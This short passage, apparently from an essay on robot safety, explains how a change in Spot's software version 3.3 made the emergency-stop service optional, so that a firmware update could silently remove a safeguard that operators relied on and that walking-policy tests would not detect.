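A firmware update is the easiest replacement to underestimate because the robot looks the same afterwards. Up to version 3.2 of Spot's software, the motors wouldn't power up until a program had set up the emergency-stop service. Boston Dynamics made the service optional in version 3.3. An operator who relied on the old behaviour could have lost this safeguard by updating the software, and a test of the walking policy would not have revealed the loss.
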